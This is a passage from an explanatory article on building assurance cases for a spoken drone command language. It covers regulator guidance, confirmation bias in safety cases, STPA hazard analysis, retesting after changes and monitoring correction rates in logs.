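Even so, the guidebook is useful to a team testing a command language. It recommends controlled tests of how well people and machines communicate intent through speech, gestures and visual signals, with measures that allow for stress, workload and fatigue. Suggested measures include accuracy, response time and how far the machine fulfils the commander's intent or instructions. The guidebook doesn't set pass marks for them, so the service would have to justify its own limit of 1 in 1,000. The department also treats formal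 verification as one part of an assurance case, alongside test results, and warns that this method may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

An earlier guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls testing of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust critical for avoiding costly rework. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a machine as much as its performance justifies.

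*Beyond Human Error*, a statement from the US Naval Postgraduate School's robotics consortium, CRUSER, is more critical. It argues that commanders who remain responsible for a machine's behaviour will avoid using it, however advanced it is, if they can't be sure what it will do. It says that current assurance methods, including the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, "do not rise to this challenge". In particular, it says no method links properties that the whole system must always have to software requirements that engineers can verify, especially when people and machines work as a team.

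In the drone case, "No misunderstood order causes a collision" is a property of the coordinator, the language and the drones together. The five sub-claims turn it into things a team can test, but people chose them, and there is no proof that they are sufficient. Zhao and Rozier relied on interviews to bridge a similar gap in air traffic control. Davis's *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, the result of a NASA-sponsored project at Collins Aerospace, aims to make the work more systematic.

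EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, deals more directly with confirmation in its guidance. It asks designers to let an AI system request a cross-check from the user when procedures require someone to validate the system's decision. The user must have enough time to intervene, and the system should choose a suitable channel, such as a visual message when the user is listening to something. EASA also advises short explanations in urgent situations and fuller ones when the workload is low. A drone interface following this advice might show a map during a busy search and save the full list of consequences for training.

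Inside Unmanned Systems describes a project by EASA and Boeing in which an experimental taxiing system would receive a spoken clearance by radio, read it back as a pilot would, plan a route and follow it. The system could repeat the words without understanding them, so the assurance case would need evidence that the readback matches the planned route.

EASA (2026) has since proposed a new issue of its guidance, with comments open until 12 August. The new issue extends to advanced automation, including operations where the user is remote or absent. An absent user can't check a preview, so more of the assurance would have to come from tests before the operation and limits on what the machine may do. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act.

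### Confirmation bias

People who set out to show that a language is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. A post on a system safety mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, adds that reviewers have the same bias as the people who write the cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

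The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, and Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had missed the main dangers and treated the work as paperwork. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the review as evidence that safety cases contributed to the accident. But as Hawkins points out, Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, which is a reason to prepare safety cases properly rather than abandon them.

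Leveson has also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson calls this a "bold statement" in *Review of "The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation"*. Offshore drilling is inherently dangerous, so the comparison alone can't show that safety cases make it worse. Confirmation bias is the stronger objection, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) accept it as credible, though they reject some other criticisms.

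In the mailing list post, the preferred approach is detailed regulation based on past experience. Aviation improved its standard phrases this way after the Tenerife collision, but drone command languages don't yet have enough history to base most of the rules on. A service will therefore probably need an assurance case and a way to limit the bias.

Hawkins recommends treating each claim as a proposal and looking for challenges to it before developing the argument further. A challenge can contradict the claim or weaken its link to the evidence. Suppose the claim is that coordinators understand "hold". A log showing that one of them sent a second drone into the holding area would contradict it. If all the test participants had helped design the language, the claim might still be true, but the test would no longer support it. Hawkins also recommends independent reviews during development, while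 the team can still change the design.

The reviewers' job should be to find failures. The service could give them the raw results and a simulator, and ask them to produce an order that a trained coordinator would misunderstand. The assurance case should list every failure they found, including any the team decided to accept.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) makes this search more systematic. The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, then look for four ways in which an instruction can cause them. For the "hold" order, these could be:

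1. Nobody gives the order when the drones are converging.
2. The coordinator gives it, but the holding area lies in Drone 1's path.
3. The order arrives too late.
4. The hold lasts too long because Drone 1 never passes.

The Department of Defense reports a case in which experts applied STPA to a drone controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety checks but before the flight test. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, and the team made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some procedures for handing control between the person and the machine were ambiguous. This is only one case, and the quality of the results depends on the analysts, but it shows that a standard approval process can miss many safety-critical issues.

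According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the Nimrod review also proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" and recommended that organisations write them in-house and keep them short. A coordinator is more likely to spot a false assumption in a short case.

### Changes after approval

An assurance case applies to the language, users and conditions that the team tested. When one of these changes, the team has to work out which sub-claims still hold:

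| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new word | Confusions across the whole vocabulary, ambiguity in the grammar, and comprehension of the new word and similar ones |
| Coordinators from another service | Choice of words, speech recognition and comprehension |
| A new speech recogniser or language model | Every test order, comparing the old and new versions |
| A new type of drone | Execution, and definitions that may not fit, such as "stop" for a drone that can't hover |
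| Night searches | The top claim and all five sub-claims |

Users may also change how they use a system without telling the designers. The Department of Defense gives the example of a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Drone coordinators might start using "hold" to keep a drone over a road as a lookout, although nobody has tested whether the drone will stay close enough to see anything.

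Some software updates need less testing than others. The department recommends isolating critical code from the rest so that testers can check minor changes quickly. A drone team could keep the "stop" command and the low-battery rule in a separate program from the translation layer. The team would still have to test that an update to the translation layer can't block either one.

The meaning of words can drift even when the software stays the same. If "hold" usually makes Drone 2 hover over one spot, crews may come to believe that it always does. The service can repeat part of the comprehension test every year and compare each crew's answers with the original ones. It can also look for orders that coordinators regularly add. If they start following "hold" with "stay right there", they may no longer understand the word as it is defined.

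The log should record each order's path from speech to formal command, as well as the readback, the outcome, the software versions and any correction or abort. The error budget can then be checked against these records. In the invented example with an echo, 3.5% of orders start out wrong and 1.4% stay wrong, so we would expect coordinators to correct 2.1%, or 21 in every 1,000. If the budget is right and orders are independent, the number corrected in 1,000 orders will usually fall between about 12 and 30.

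Forty corrections would suggest that errors have become more common. Five could mean that the recogniser has improved or that coordinators have stopped checking. The simulator test for habitual approval, which uses deliberately wrong readbacks, can show which.

Corrections don't reveal the errors that coordinators missed. Some of these errors will lead to aborts, in which a coordinator approves an order and then stops the drone. Since people also abort orders when they change their minds, the service should ask for the reason after the mission. An error that caused no trouble may not have led to an abort, so the service should also replay a random sample of completed orders and ask the coordinators whether each drone did what they wanted.

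The department recommends continued monitoring partly because many of the most serious failures are very rare. A service that gives 200 "hold" orders a year would need 15 years to collect 3,000. Several services could reach that number sooner by pooling their logs, if they use the same version of the language and record errors in the same way.
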